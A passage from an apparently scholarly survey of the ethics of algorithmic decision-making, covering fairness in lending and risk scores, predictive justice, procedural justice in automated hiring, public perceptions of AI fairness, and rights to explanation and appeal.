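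Hellman has replied that their intuitions may simply differ here. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, also thinks that the principle gets some of its appeal from a separate duty, which he calls the proportionality duty, and that algorithms rarely breach some versions of the principle.

Eidelson's objection does seem to weaken premise 4 in Darnell's case, because a low income would predict default whatever had caused it. But accepting the objection means that Darnell has no more claim on the lender than a man who is equally poor because his business failed. Some readers will find that hard to accept, though it is easier if Darnell's extra claim is against the employers who turned him away.

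Eidelson's own argument is forward-looking and has two steps. The first is that inequality does special harm when it follows visible identities such as race and sex. Employers start to treat the visible trait as a sign of skill, and people who expect rejection invest less in their skills, which makes the employers' belief come true. Segregation concentrates the damage among relatives and neighbours. Stigma makes the public slower to help. As an example, Eidelson contrasts the American response to crack in black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

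Accurate selection then reproduces the pattern, because people who have had worse opportunities have, on average, less of what employers and lenders look for. This would happen even if an all-knowing employer picked the 50 applicants who would do the job best.

Real predictions make matters worse because of what Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. A decision-maker who chooses the people who seem most certain to succeed will overlook more of a disadvantaged group's best people. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, reaches a similar result formally. Uncertainty alone often gives groups with lower average outcomes a higher false negative rate, and can do so even if the classifier ignores group membership.

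Eidelson therefore thinks the lender should care about Darnell's application because many such refusals together keep black families poorer than white ones. This reason would be just as strong if no past wrong had caused the pattern of inequality. It also covers cases that Hellman's principle misses, such as a needless minimum height for prison guards, which keeps women out although no earlier wrong made them shorter. But it doesn't imply that the lender wrongs Darnell personally, and it depends on consequences. If easier loans mostly ended in foreclosure, it would support the stricter rule.

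### Predictive justice

Both arguments concern what decision-makers do with a prediction. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that the prediction itself can be unjust. They hold that a model is predictively just only if any improvement in its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups would require a disproportionate decline for systematically advantaged ones.

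The most accurate model available can still fail this test. For example, a developer might have three models to choose from for a population of 900 people from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one.

| | Errors, advantaged group | Errors, disadvantaged group | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 120 |
| Model 2 | 108 (12%) | 15 (15%) | 123 |
| Model 3 | 225 (25%) | 14 (14%) | 239 |

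A developer who cares only about overall accuracy will choose model 1. Model 2 halves the disadvantaged group's error rate and raises the other group's by two percentage points, so model 1 is unjust on any plausible reading of "disproportionate". The principle does not require model 3, which prevents one more error in the disadvantaged group but causes 117 more in the advantaged group. In cases between these, someone has to judge how large a loss is disproportionate.

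Lazar and Stone justify giving priority to disadvantaged groups partly as a remedy for past injustice. They also hold that tools which treat advantaged people as the normal case help sustain injustice. How serious a shortfall is depends first on whether anyone could avoid it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites computer science research according to which several equally accurate models almost always exist for a given prediction problem. This makes it harder for a developer who has not looked for alternatives to call a shortfall unavoidable, although there may be no alternative that works better for the group in question.

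The reason for the shortfall also matters. Exam-monitoring software may work worse for students with darker skin partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm, and that is worse than a gap caused by an innocent statistical artefact. Lazar and Stone consider the gap between Hedden's two rooms innocent. The power of the model's user matters too, because a powerful organisation does more to sustain injustice by acquiescing in it. It is therefore worse for a state to adopt an unjust model than for a small contractor to adopt the same one.

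Lazar and Stone place their view between two others. Minimalists want developers to concentrate on performance and leave social costs to policy-makers. But as the table shows, "performance" could mean the total number of errors or the number in each group, and choosing between them is already a moral decision. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends a related division of labour, in which a single formal criterion determines whether a procedure is fair and distributive justice is a separate question. Maximalists want developers to build just societies as well as just algorithms. Lazar and Stone agree that justice in outcomes matters more than justice in predictions, but deny that engineers have the authority to bring about just outcomes by adjusting a model, because doing so may bypass the democratic process.

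That is one reason they judge predictions apart from decisions. Another is the risk of circularity. A judge who detains a man wants to justify the decision by pointing to the prediction, which she cannot do if the prediction was sound only because it led to the right decision. They also fear that developers who don't keep the two apart will end up building models to support political ends. They propose testing a model at every threshold that a reasonable decider might use, and leaving the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to make it. This test still requires some knowledge of the decision, since nobody can say which thresholds are reasonable without knowing whether a high score leads to prison or to a training course.

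Predictive justice does little to help Darnell. If the 12% prediction for him is right and no available model predicts better for people like him, the model meets the standard and the lender may still turn him down.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, compare two imaginary policing systems. One uses historical crime data to predict where crime will occur and sends extra patrols there. The other has cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and sends officers to the scene. Both systems send more police to minority neighbourhoods because segregation and disinvestment have concentrated violent crime there. Both therefore expose more innocent residents to stops and shootings, yet the first system seems less fair.

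Existing theories, they argue, do not explain why:

- Error rates are unequal under both systems, and if the city demanded stronger evidence from the predictive system until its false positive rate matched the other's, it would still seem less fair.
- Race influences where both systems send the police, so causal accounts of fairness object to both.
- Both add to the harm of earlier injustice, so Hellman's principle counts against both.
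- Both operate in the same unjust society, which is why Loi and colleagues think predictive justice cannot separate them.
- Mistrust of prediction as such goes too far, because hardly anyone objects when police expect pickpockets at a busy station.

The fourth point overlooks that Lazar and Stone also consider whether a shortfall is avoidable and what caused it. The two systems could differ in both respects.

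Loi and colleagues propose asking whether the evidence would still be good in a similar world without the relevant injustice. An assessor first identifies the mechanism that makes the evidence informative and checks whether unjust practices are part of it. If they are, the assessor considers whether the link would hold without them. Camera footage passes because a camera would record an offender in a just society too. Past crime in a segregated neighbourhood fails because, without redlining (the refusal of mortgages in black areas) and the poverty that followed, the locations of past crimes would do little to predict the locations of new ones. Past theft at a station passes because crowds attract thieves anywhere.

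Evidence that fails the test can still be used. Failing calls for caution when the response is punitive, but it strengthens the case for a supportive response. If housing problems predict that a drug will work badly because patients miss appointments, the hospital has a reason to help with transport rather than withhold the drug. If diabetes makes the drug less effective, the evidence passes, even if injustice made diabetes more common among the patients concerned. The biological link would exist in a just world too, and ignoring it would not help those patients.

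Loi and colleagues argue that an assessor can rely on reasonable confidence about particular links, even if nobody knows what a just world would look like. For example, they are confident that a postcode would stop predicting creditworthiness in a society without residential segregation or racial stratification.

Darnell's postcode fails their test as evidence for a lender, but his income passes, since people with little money would have trouble repaying loans in a just society too. Hellman would resist this result. His income is like the diabetes, a real obstacle with an unjust cause. The test therefore identifies tainted evidence but does not protect someone whom injustice has really made a worse risk.

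### Predictions that help bring about what they predict

*Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2024) describes how a risk score can also help cause the crime it predicts. In its invented case, Tyler, an 18-year-old with no record, is arrested on a drug charge. A program rates him high-risk, so the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. There, another inmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. After his release, he kills a man during a robbery for the gang. Anyone checking the program's accuracy would count his score as a correct prediction.

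A risk score can be self-fulfilling if it helps send someone to prison, because prison makes some people more likely to offend. In Eric Loomis's case, a Wisconsin court cited his COMPAS score among its reasons for ruling out probation, although it later said that it would have passed the same sentence without the score. Several studies have found more reoffending among people who went to prison than among otherwise similar people who did not, though judges may have jailed the riskier ones for reasons that the data don't show. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that a self-fulfilling score is possible, but they don't document a case of one.

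The usual checks would miss this problem. The original example is blue hair, and the numbers here are added to illustrate it. Suppose everyone has a 40% chance of reoffending after prison and a 20% chance after probation. By a fluke, judges jailed 90 of 100 defendants with blue hair and 10 of 100 others, and put the rest on probation. Then 38% of the blue-haired defendants and 22% of the others reoffended. A program trained on these records will treat blue hair as a risk factor, and its scores will stay perfectly calibrated as long as judges keep sentencing the same way. Comparing prisoners only with prisoners, and probationers only with probationers, would show that hair colour makes no difference.

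For this reason, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want developers to provide a separate prediction for each possible sentence. A judge who is told that a defendant's risk is 40% after prison and 20% on probation can see that part of the risk comes from her own decision. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no existing tool that does this. Lending decisions can also raise risk, because a higher interest rate makes a struggling borrower more likely to default.

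### The harm in refusing accurate evidence

If a lender ignores risk scores and lends to 100 people who each have a 30% risk of default, about 30 of the people the principle was supposed to help will default, and many may lose their homes. Other customers may have to cover the losses. A court that ignores a sound prediction may release someone who goes on to hurt a neighbour. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*, add that predictions may improve decisions, and that the human judgement that would replace them has its own biases.

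These are good reasons not to throw accurate evidence away, but they do not settle what a decision-maker should do with it. Eidelson cites economists who advise leaving the estimate alone and changing how one uses it, for instance by setting a different threshold. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, use two counterexamples to show that an unjust cause does not always call for equal selection rates.

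Deciding who should pay is often harder. If only one insurer charged Amy the ordinary rate, it could lose customers to its rivals, so Hellman suggests that a law may have to bind all insurers. By one count she cites, 42 American states prohibit at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. A public guarantee covering the lender's expected loss of $200 would let Darnell borrow without making the lender pay for what employers did to him. At a 30% risk of default, a guarantee would protect only the lender, and a higher income would probably help Darnell more than a mortgage.

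## Fair procedure

Darnell objects to what a lender does with an accurate prediction. A person can also object to how someone reached a decision about her, even if the decision was right. Suppose a software fault hides the second page of every two-page application, but the model still happens to shortlist the 50 best applicants. The other 950 would have missed out anyway, but the employer judged them on half of what they sent. Whether they have a grievance depends on how a fair procedure relates to a fair result.

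### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether there is a standard for the right result independent of the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to meet it.

Perfect procedural justice has both an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure guaranteed to produce that outcome. Rawls's example is a cake that several people should share equally. One of them cuts it and takes the last slice. He cuts equal slices because the others would take any larger ones first.

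Imperfect procedural justice has a standard for the correct outcome but no procedure that is sure to reach it. A criminal trial should convict defendants who committed the crime and acquit everyone else, but a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

Pure procedural justice has no standard for a fair outcome apart from the procedure itself. If people freely make a series of fair bets, any division of the money that results is fair, because nobody can say who ought to have won. But the bets must actually take place, so a casino can't give one player the pot on the grounds that she might have won it.

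A program that checks licence numbers against a complete register comes close to perfect procedural justice. Most predictions, like criminal trials, are cases of imperfect procedural justice. In hiring, for example, some applicants would do the job well and others would not, but no available method always tells them apart. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) likewise decline to treat algorithmic decisions in general as pure procedures, because their fairness often depends on an independent standard for just outcomes. Hiring can still have a pure element. If 80 applicants are equally good and there are 50 interviews, no particular 50 are the right ones, and the employer can only choose among them fairly, perhaps by lottery.

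The classification matters when an employer defends its model by pointing to the results. If 40 of the model's 50 picks would do the job well, compared with 30 of a human recruiter's, that is a reason to prefer the model, just as convicting fewer innocent people is a reason to prefer one set of rules of evidence over another. The employer can't use this defence for the choice among the 80 equally good applicants. If the model breaks the tie by taking whichever files came first, the employer can't justify the result to the applicant whose file came last by pointing out how good the chosen applicants are, because she is just as good.

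Even where outcomes matter, a correct outcome doesn't show that the procedure was fair. If a judge tosses a coin and convicts a guilty man, the man gets the verdict he deserves without a real trial. A good record over many cases shows that a method is reliable, but not that anyone weighed the evidence in his case. Accuracy justifies an employer's decision even less than a court's, because the law defines guilt, whereas an employer decides for itself what counts as doing the job well. A model can therefore predict very accurately who will meet a standard that nobody has justified.

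### What the like cases maxim leaves out

Many philosophers think a procedure is just only if it treats like cases alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach give the usual reason, that treating them differently is arbitrary. People form legitimate expectations based on the rules, and a decision-maker who makes unannounced exceptions violates those expectations. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach apply this requirement to private lenders as well as courts, because lenders also help shape society. Software might seem ideal for treating like cases alike, because fatigue and favouritism don't affect it.

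The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the maxim incomplete by itself, because it doesn't specify which likenesses count. A formal version by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues makes the gap easy to see. It starts with a number *d*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1 for how different two people are with respect to the task, and requires that

D(M(*x*), M(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where M(*x*) gives the probability of each outcome for *x*, and D is the statistical distance between two sets of probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview can differ by at most ten percentage points. But someone has to supply *d*. One employer may put a distance of 0 between an applicant with a two-year career break and an otherwise identical one without it, while another puts 0.5. Both can satisfy the formula and treat the first applicant very differently.

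The formula also covers only half of the maxim as Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach state it, since they add that different cases should be treated differently. The formula sets an upper limit on differences in treatment, so it can't require any. The judge who refuses parole to everyone satisfies it, because all prisoners have the same zero chance of release. But fairness sometimes requires a decision-maker to ignore a real difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airports, which scan everyone's bags although some passengers pose more risk. Searching the riskier passengers more might be more efficient, but it can seem unfair.

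### Four mortgage applicants

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach propose that in an unjust society, part of what makes cases alike or different is how injustice has affected the people concerned. In their example, an American mortgage company uses machine learning to estimate credit risk. The law bars it from using race or sex. Its estimates are accurate, and it gives the same answer to people with the same risk, whatever group they belong to. Four people with a high risk of default apply:

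- A is a single mother who has no reliable, affordable childcare near her home or work. As a result, she has gaps in her employment.
- B and C are a couple in a district that lenders once redlined. Its schools are underfunded, it has few public amenities, and there is a polluting highway nearby.
- D presents a credit risk too, but has not suffered injustice, or at least not to the same degree.

Structural injustice affects both what A, B and C can put on their applications, such as their postcode and work history, and how likely they are to default. The postcode predicts default because of this common cause. The predictions stay accurate as long as the injustice persists, but the postcode still fails the test that Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti set for evidence.

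The lender sees four similar risks and refuses all four people. If the cause of a person's risk is morally relevant, then A, B and C are unlike D, and the lender violates the like cases maxim while seeming to follow it. Since procedural justice requires following the maxim, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that the procedure itself is unjust, not only its results.

Deleting more data from the files would not help, because even a neighbourhood's average temperature can reveal redlining. Redlined areas have more pavement and fewer trees. Deletion also makes it harder for a loan officer to find out how much injustice has shaped a score. Adding race and sex as separate variables and summing their effects is not enough either. Black women may be in paid work more often than both white women and black men and still face disadvantages that neither group faces. A refusal can also harm some applicants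 more than others. If two similar applicants, Ana, who is black, and Betty, who is white, are both refused a loan, Ana may lose more because other institutions are also more likely to turn her down.

### Wide procedural justice and the duty of caution

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach propose a standard they call "wide procedural justice", which has two parts. Decision-makers must treat like cases alike, taking into account how structural injustice makes people similar or different. The people who rely on an algorithm must also examine its outputs critically in order to reduce injustice.

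The second part rules out what they call doxastic negligence, meaning negligence in forming beliefs. A loan officer is negligent if she forms a belief about how to treat an applicant purely from the algorithm's output, without considering whether the output settles the matter. This is so even if her belief turns out to be right. When the system labels someone a high risk, she should ask how much the applicant stands to lose and what options she has besides approving or refusing the loan, such as a different interest rate or a referral to social services. She should also consider whether her own biases or gaps in her knowledge make it too early to form a view.

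If a decision-maker is reasonably certain that injustice has put one applicant in a different position from another with the same score, she should offer that applicant better terms. If she is unsure, she should suspend judgement, look for more information without invading the applicant's privacy, and in the meantime follow a general rule that gives people in this position the benefit of the doubt.

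One objection is that so much caution would halt lending. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that injustice on a massive scale is worse than slow decisions, and that suspending belief doesn't rule out action. A lender can approve more loans to disadvantaged groups, or at least treat its refusals as easy to revise. This reply is more convincing for mortgages than for a job shortlist. A recruiter who spent ten minutes on each of the 950 rejected files would need about 158 hours, or four working weeks. The employer might reasonably check a sample instead, along with any file where the model relied on something like a career break.

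### Is this still procedure?

A sceptic can say that Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach have built substantive justice into their account of procedure. The mortgage company used the same criteria for A and D and judged both correctly by them. When A complains that a lack of childcare should not prevent her from getting a loan, she seems to be objecting to the criteria themselves, and so to who gets what. The definition of wide procedural justice even includes the aim of reducing substantive injustice.

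Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that nobody can apply the like cases maxim without some substantive standard, so every procedure relies on one. They also reply that by "procedure" they mean the whole sequence that leads to a decision, including what people do with the output. They add that a sceptic who would rather call the duty of caution something else can still accept everything they recommend.

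The first reply shows that a procedure needs a standard from somewhere, but "same credit risk, same answer" is also a standard, and choosing between it and theirs requires an argument about distribution. The second reply works better for some of their demands than for others. An officer's duty to think before she acts on a score is procedural, because two people who disagree about who should get loans could still agree on it, and she can breach it even when her decision is right. The same two people would not agree that A should get better terms than D, because that depends on whether victims of injustice have a special claim on lenders, which is what Hellman and Eidelson dispute.

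In Rawls's terms, wide procedural justice looks like imperfect procedural justice with a new independent standard, the reduction of injustice. The label matters in practice because it affects what would resolve A's complaint. A public guarantee that gets her the loan may fully resolve a complaint about distribution, but a complaint about procedure would remain because the lender never considered her properly.

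### What people judge to be fair

Psychologists have studied when people feel that a procedure is fair. In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker compared ways of settling disputes and found that people preferred to present their own side of the case, which researchers call voice, even when someone else made the decision. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted voice mainly because it gave them some control over the result. Later findings, recounted in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), suggested that people also valued it for other reasons. Robert Folger found in 1977 that voice could make people feel less unjustly treated without improving the outcome, and a 1990 study found that it raised fairness ratings even when it came too late to change the decision. One explanation is that being asked for their side shows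 people that they matter.

Under Gerald Leventhal's broader 1980 criteria, a fair procedure is consistent, free from bias, accurate, open to correction, representative of the people it affects, and ethical. A hiring model could be consistent and accurate but still fail the correction criterion if nobody reads rejected applicants' replies.

Wang and colleagues tested whether applicants value procedure only because it corrects mistakes. They recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through an online panel. Each chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems, picking the one she would rather have evaluate her. The researchers independently randomized six features of the systems, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). The table shows how much each change raised the chance that a respondent would choose a system.

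| Change to the system | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |

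The value applicants placed on human review changed by close to zero as the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected rose from 10% to 30%, and the results rule out a change of more than three percentage points in either direction. If applicants wanted review only for the errors it corrects, they should have valued it more at the higher rate, when it could help up to 30 of every 100 qualified applicants instead of 10. The advantage of having a human involved did not grow either. It was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest.

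This is good evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction theory, but it doesn't show that people value procedure for its own sake. Respondents may have doubted that an employer with a bad system would run a good review. Someone who just counted the attractive features of each system would also produce a flat pattern. And the choices were hypothetical, with reviews that took no time or effort.

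### Feeling fair and being fair

People may see a procedure as fair even when it isn't. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants generally considered machine judges less fair than human ones. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate.

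The result is a problem for anyone who would test a procedure by asking people whether it seems fair. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, propose two conditions for a fair system: it must verifiably meet formal criteria, and the people it affects must judge it fair. Their framework is at an early stage and has no data yet. They also suggest that people judge a system by their own picture of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. If so, the second condition is too strong. An employer could meet it by telling applicants that a person reviews every rejection, even if that person gets only five seconds per file. The employer could also fail it by explaining a careful procedure badly.

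People's judgements are still useful evidence of what they think others owe them, especially when they know how the procedure works. But an employer can't infer consent from behaviour, because people who need a job can't always avoid procedures they think are unfair. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 7.8% of respondents doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it.

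### Does fairness require a human decider?

Both experiments suggest that people want a human to decide, and some philosophers think they are right to want this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Eggert points out that moral duties do not bind machines, and that machines lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. A loan officer can be moved by knowing that a refusal will make a family homeless, while a scoring program can at most include that fact as a variable. Eggert developed these ideas for weapons and self-driving cars, which can kill people, so applying them to a rejected job application requires further argument. According to Schmidt Sciences, which supports her current project, the project still leaves open whether people have a right against algorithmic decisions in some contexts.

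Drawing on Rawls, Schultz (2026) argues in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?* that justice requires people to treat one another as free, meaning as able to form and revise their own idea of a good life, and as sources of claims that count in their own right. An algorithm that estimates a defendant's chance of fleeing at 75% treats him as something to predict. This doesn't change if a judge reads out the score, a role Schultz calls "merely performative". A judge with independent reasons might satisfy the requirement.

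The argument that prediction is incompatible with treating people as free applies equally to human judges, who also predict whether defendants will flee. If it is right, bail hearings were unjust long before there were computers. But people routinely predict what their friends will do without thinking them any less free. Fairness seems to depend on whether the court lets the defendant answer the prediction and gives him reasons he could in principle accept, which it can do or fail to do with or without software.

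Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), avoids this difficulty by accepting that an AI system might always reach the same conclusions as human experts. Susienka argues that someone facing life in prison, or an insurer's refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it means for a human life. Leaving the decision to a machine fails to respect the person affected and weakens the decision-maker's own capacity for responsibility. The argument covers high-stakes decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, such as judges and doctors. It has much less force for an employer choosing which of 1,000 strangers to interview.

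Human decisions can also be unfair. Alex Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges saw a recommendation based on a risk score and could depart from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was black. Unless they knew something relevant that the score left out, they were treating like cases differently. Van Oosterum (2025), in *Automated Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people often rationalise their decisions afterwards, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that moved them. People can also be inconsistent, and if two recruiters would give opposite answers on the same CV, an applicant's chances depend on which of them reads it. Combining humans and algorithms does not reliably solve these problems. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reviewers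 deferred to the recommendation they were meant to check, or made the decisions less accurate when they intervened.

This evidence shows that insisting on a human judge may lead to more wrong decisions, though it does not refute Susienka, who would want one even if the machine were equally good. Suppose a recruiter wrongly rejects 30 of 100 qualified applicants and a model wrongly rejects 10. Choosing the recruiter denies 20 more qualified applicants an interview. For a prison sentence, a human judge may be worth some loss of accuracy, though bias against black defendants is itself a failure of respect. For a first round of job applications, it is hard to see how having a recruiter decide could make up for those 20 rejections.

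Much of what Eggert values is still possible if the model makes the first selection. A recruiter with the time and authority to overrule the model can consider cases it wasn't built for, such as an applicant who spent two years caring for a dying parent. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a nominal human in the process doesn't give the applicant anything to invoke against the decision. She can make use of the recruiter's judgement only if she learns why the model rejected her and can ask for another review.

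## Explanation and appeal

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for rating the city's teachers, and used its scores to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation", a question that would have been just as valid if every dismissal had been deserved.

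### Due process and self-advocacy

Due process in American law has long required a government body to tell a person when it plans to take something important from her, and to let her challenge the decision. In 2008 the legal scholar Danielle Citron applied this requirement to automated decisions under the name "technological due process". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea is that fair treatment includes giving the person some information about how the system reached its result and, in some settings, a chance to be heard.

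A notice of a decision can contain too little information to act on. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions in a pilot programme, people received letters refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have phoned a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now they had no one to call. People need both an explanation of what went wrong and a right of appeal to somebody who can reopen the case, because either is of little use without the other.

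Due process binds governments, so an employer can say that it doesn't apply. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, discusses both Bax and the Indiana letters, and defends a moral right that reaches some private organisations too. It protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of three abilities:

- representation, the ability to make one's interests and values known to the people who write the rules;
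- agency, the ability to plan one's conduct so as to meet the rules;
- accountability, the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected.

Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, has none of these. He never learns the charge or the court's rules, so he can neither obey the rules nor defend himself.

Vredenburgh uses a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon to decide when such an interest supports a right. The interest must be weighty, widespread and under threat, the right must protect it better than the alternatives would, and the burdens of that protection must be tolerable for everyone. Vredenburgh thinks a right to explanation passes this test in institutions that give some people authority over others who can't realistically opt out.

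People need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the decision-maker's reasons for treating a piece of information as relevant. A sceptic might say that they need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to provide, but Kyle Behm's case suggests that they need more. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. The applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal employment commission. Most rejected applicants have no lawyer in the family. If they learn only that they scored red, they can't tell what the employer thought the score showed about them, or whether the employer was right.

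A full account of every decision would be expensive and would confuse most people who received it. Vredenburgh therefore asks for the general rules and the reasons behind them, along with free access to experts who can help people use them. Knowing the general rule is often enough to spot a mistake, even without knowing how the system handled a particular case. An Australian government program, for example, looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A fruit picker who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would count as earning $1,000 every fortnight, so she would seem to have claimed benefits she wasn't entitled to in the months when she had no work.

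It is less clear how much of this an employer owes, and Vredenburgh leaves open how far the right extends into the labour market. Being turned down for a single job matters less than being refused a loan, for which American law already requires lenders to give their principal reasons. Applicants for benefits such as jobs have no claim to understand the criteria fully, but they do have a claim to be about equally well placed to meet them. If some of the 1,000 applicants had a friend at the firm who told them what the model scores highly, the rest would have grounds for complaint.

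### Public rules and due consideration

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, starts from the idea that laws must be public, clear and prospective, so that people can learn what the law requires before they act. If a high risk score can lead to a search or a longer sentence, then whatever raises the score can have legal consequences, and people should be able to learn about it in advance too. Jorgensen adds that the factors must be within people's control. A man who learns that his postcode raises his score gains little if he can't afford to move. Burdens that people can't avoid must bring greater benefits to those same people.

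Police might object that criminals will game a score once they know how it works. Jorgensen replies that gaming is a problem only if a factor in the score is weakly linked to crime and people can easily change it without changing their criminal behaviour. Someone who stops buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate to avoid attention also has less to make a bomb with. And if the link is weak, Jorgensen thinks the state can't justify secretly using the factor against people who have done nothing wrong.

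Neither secrecy nor complexity seems to have added much accuracy in criminal justice. COMPAS used up to 137 features of a person's file and was right about 68% of the time. Jorgensen cites research in which a simple formula with seven features did about as well, and one using only date of birth and number of convictions did no worse. This was the evidence on predicting arrests as of 2021, and it doesn't show that simple methods will match complex ones at reading job applications.

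Vredenburgh and Jorgensen value explanation instrumentally, for what people can do with it. But suppose an employer correctly rejected a woman who has since retired. She can't use an explanation to correct an error or plan ahead. On a non-instrumental view, the employer may still owe her one as a matter of respect.

Behrends, Basl and Grant make an argument of this kind in *What we owe to decision-subjects*. They hold that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. Some of these duties concern how decision-makers form beliefs about a person, and others concern how they act on those beliefs. Using an opaque system can violate both kinds. In the hiring case, a recruiter who can't tell whether the model used an applicant's surname or ignored the second page of her résumé can't claim that anyone considered her properly. On this argument, the recruiter needs to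 understand the grounds of the decision before making it. Writing to the applicant afterwards would not make up for failing to do so, although a recruiter who had understood the grounds could usually give her a truthful explanation.

### The rule, the factors and what would have changed the result

These arguments call for different kinds of explanation, which are easiest to tell apart in a simple system. Suppose the employer gives 4 points for each year of experience and 20 for a licence, subtracts 1 point for each month out of work, and interviews everyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with seven years' experience, a licence and a six-month gap scores 28 + 20 − 6 = 42.

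| Explanation | What the employer tells her | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The general rule | The points for each item, and the cutoff of 50 | Prepare her next application, or object to counting gaps |
| The factors in her case | 28 for experience, 20 for the licence, −6 for the gap | Check whether the employer has her dates right |
| What would have changed the result | Two more years of experience | Decide whether to try again |

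Jorgensen's argument requires telling people the general rule in advance. Correcting a mistake or considering someone properly often requires knowing the factors in the particular case. Information about what would have changed the result helps people plan, but on its own it can encourage them to focus on raising their score. An applicant might learn that a certain phrase in her CV would have got her an interview, and add it without becoming any better at the job. Vredenburgh would rather tell people what generally leads to the outcome the decision-maker cares about, such as repaying a loan.

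A true explanation can also mislead. Only the gap lowered this applicant's score, but without it she would have scored 48 and still missed the cutoff. If the employer told her only that the gap had counted against her, she might well blame it for the rejection. The table also contains no reason why a month out of work should take a point off a score.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply what people want from an explanation, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further in *No Right to an Explanation*. According to a 2025 summary by the research group MINT, they think a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor's doubt is most justified for neural networks, which have no explicit rule that, for example, deducts a point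 for each month an applicant was out of work. Even then, an employer using one can publish and defend the instructions it gave the system.

### Are human minds any clearer?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer, for example, may favor an applicant because of his suit but sincerely cite his income as the reason. The paper's objection is not to explanation as such, but to demanding an account of a machine's inner workings when a judge or an official need only give reasons.

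Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise seems doubtful. If a recruiter and a model both leave applicants guessing, both may be explaining less than they should. Vredenburgh's argument applies to human bureaucracies anyway, including the court that tries Josef K.

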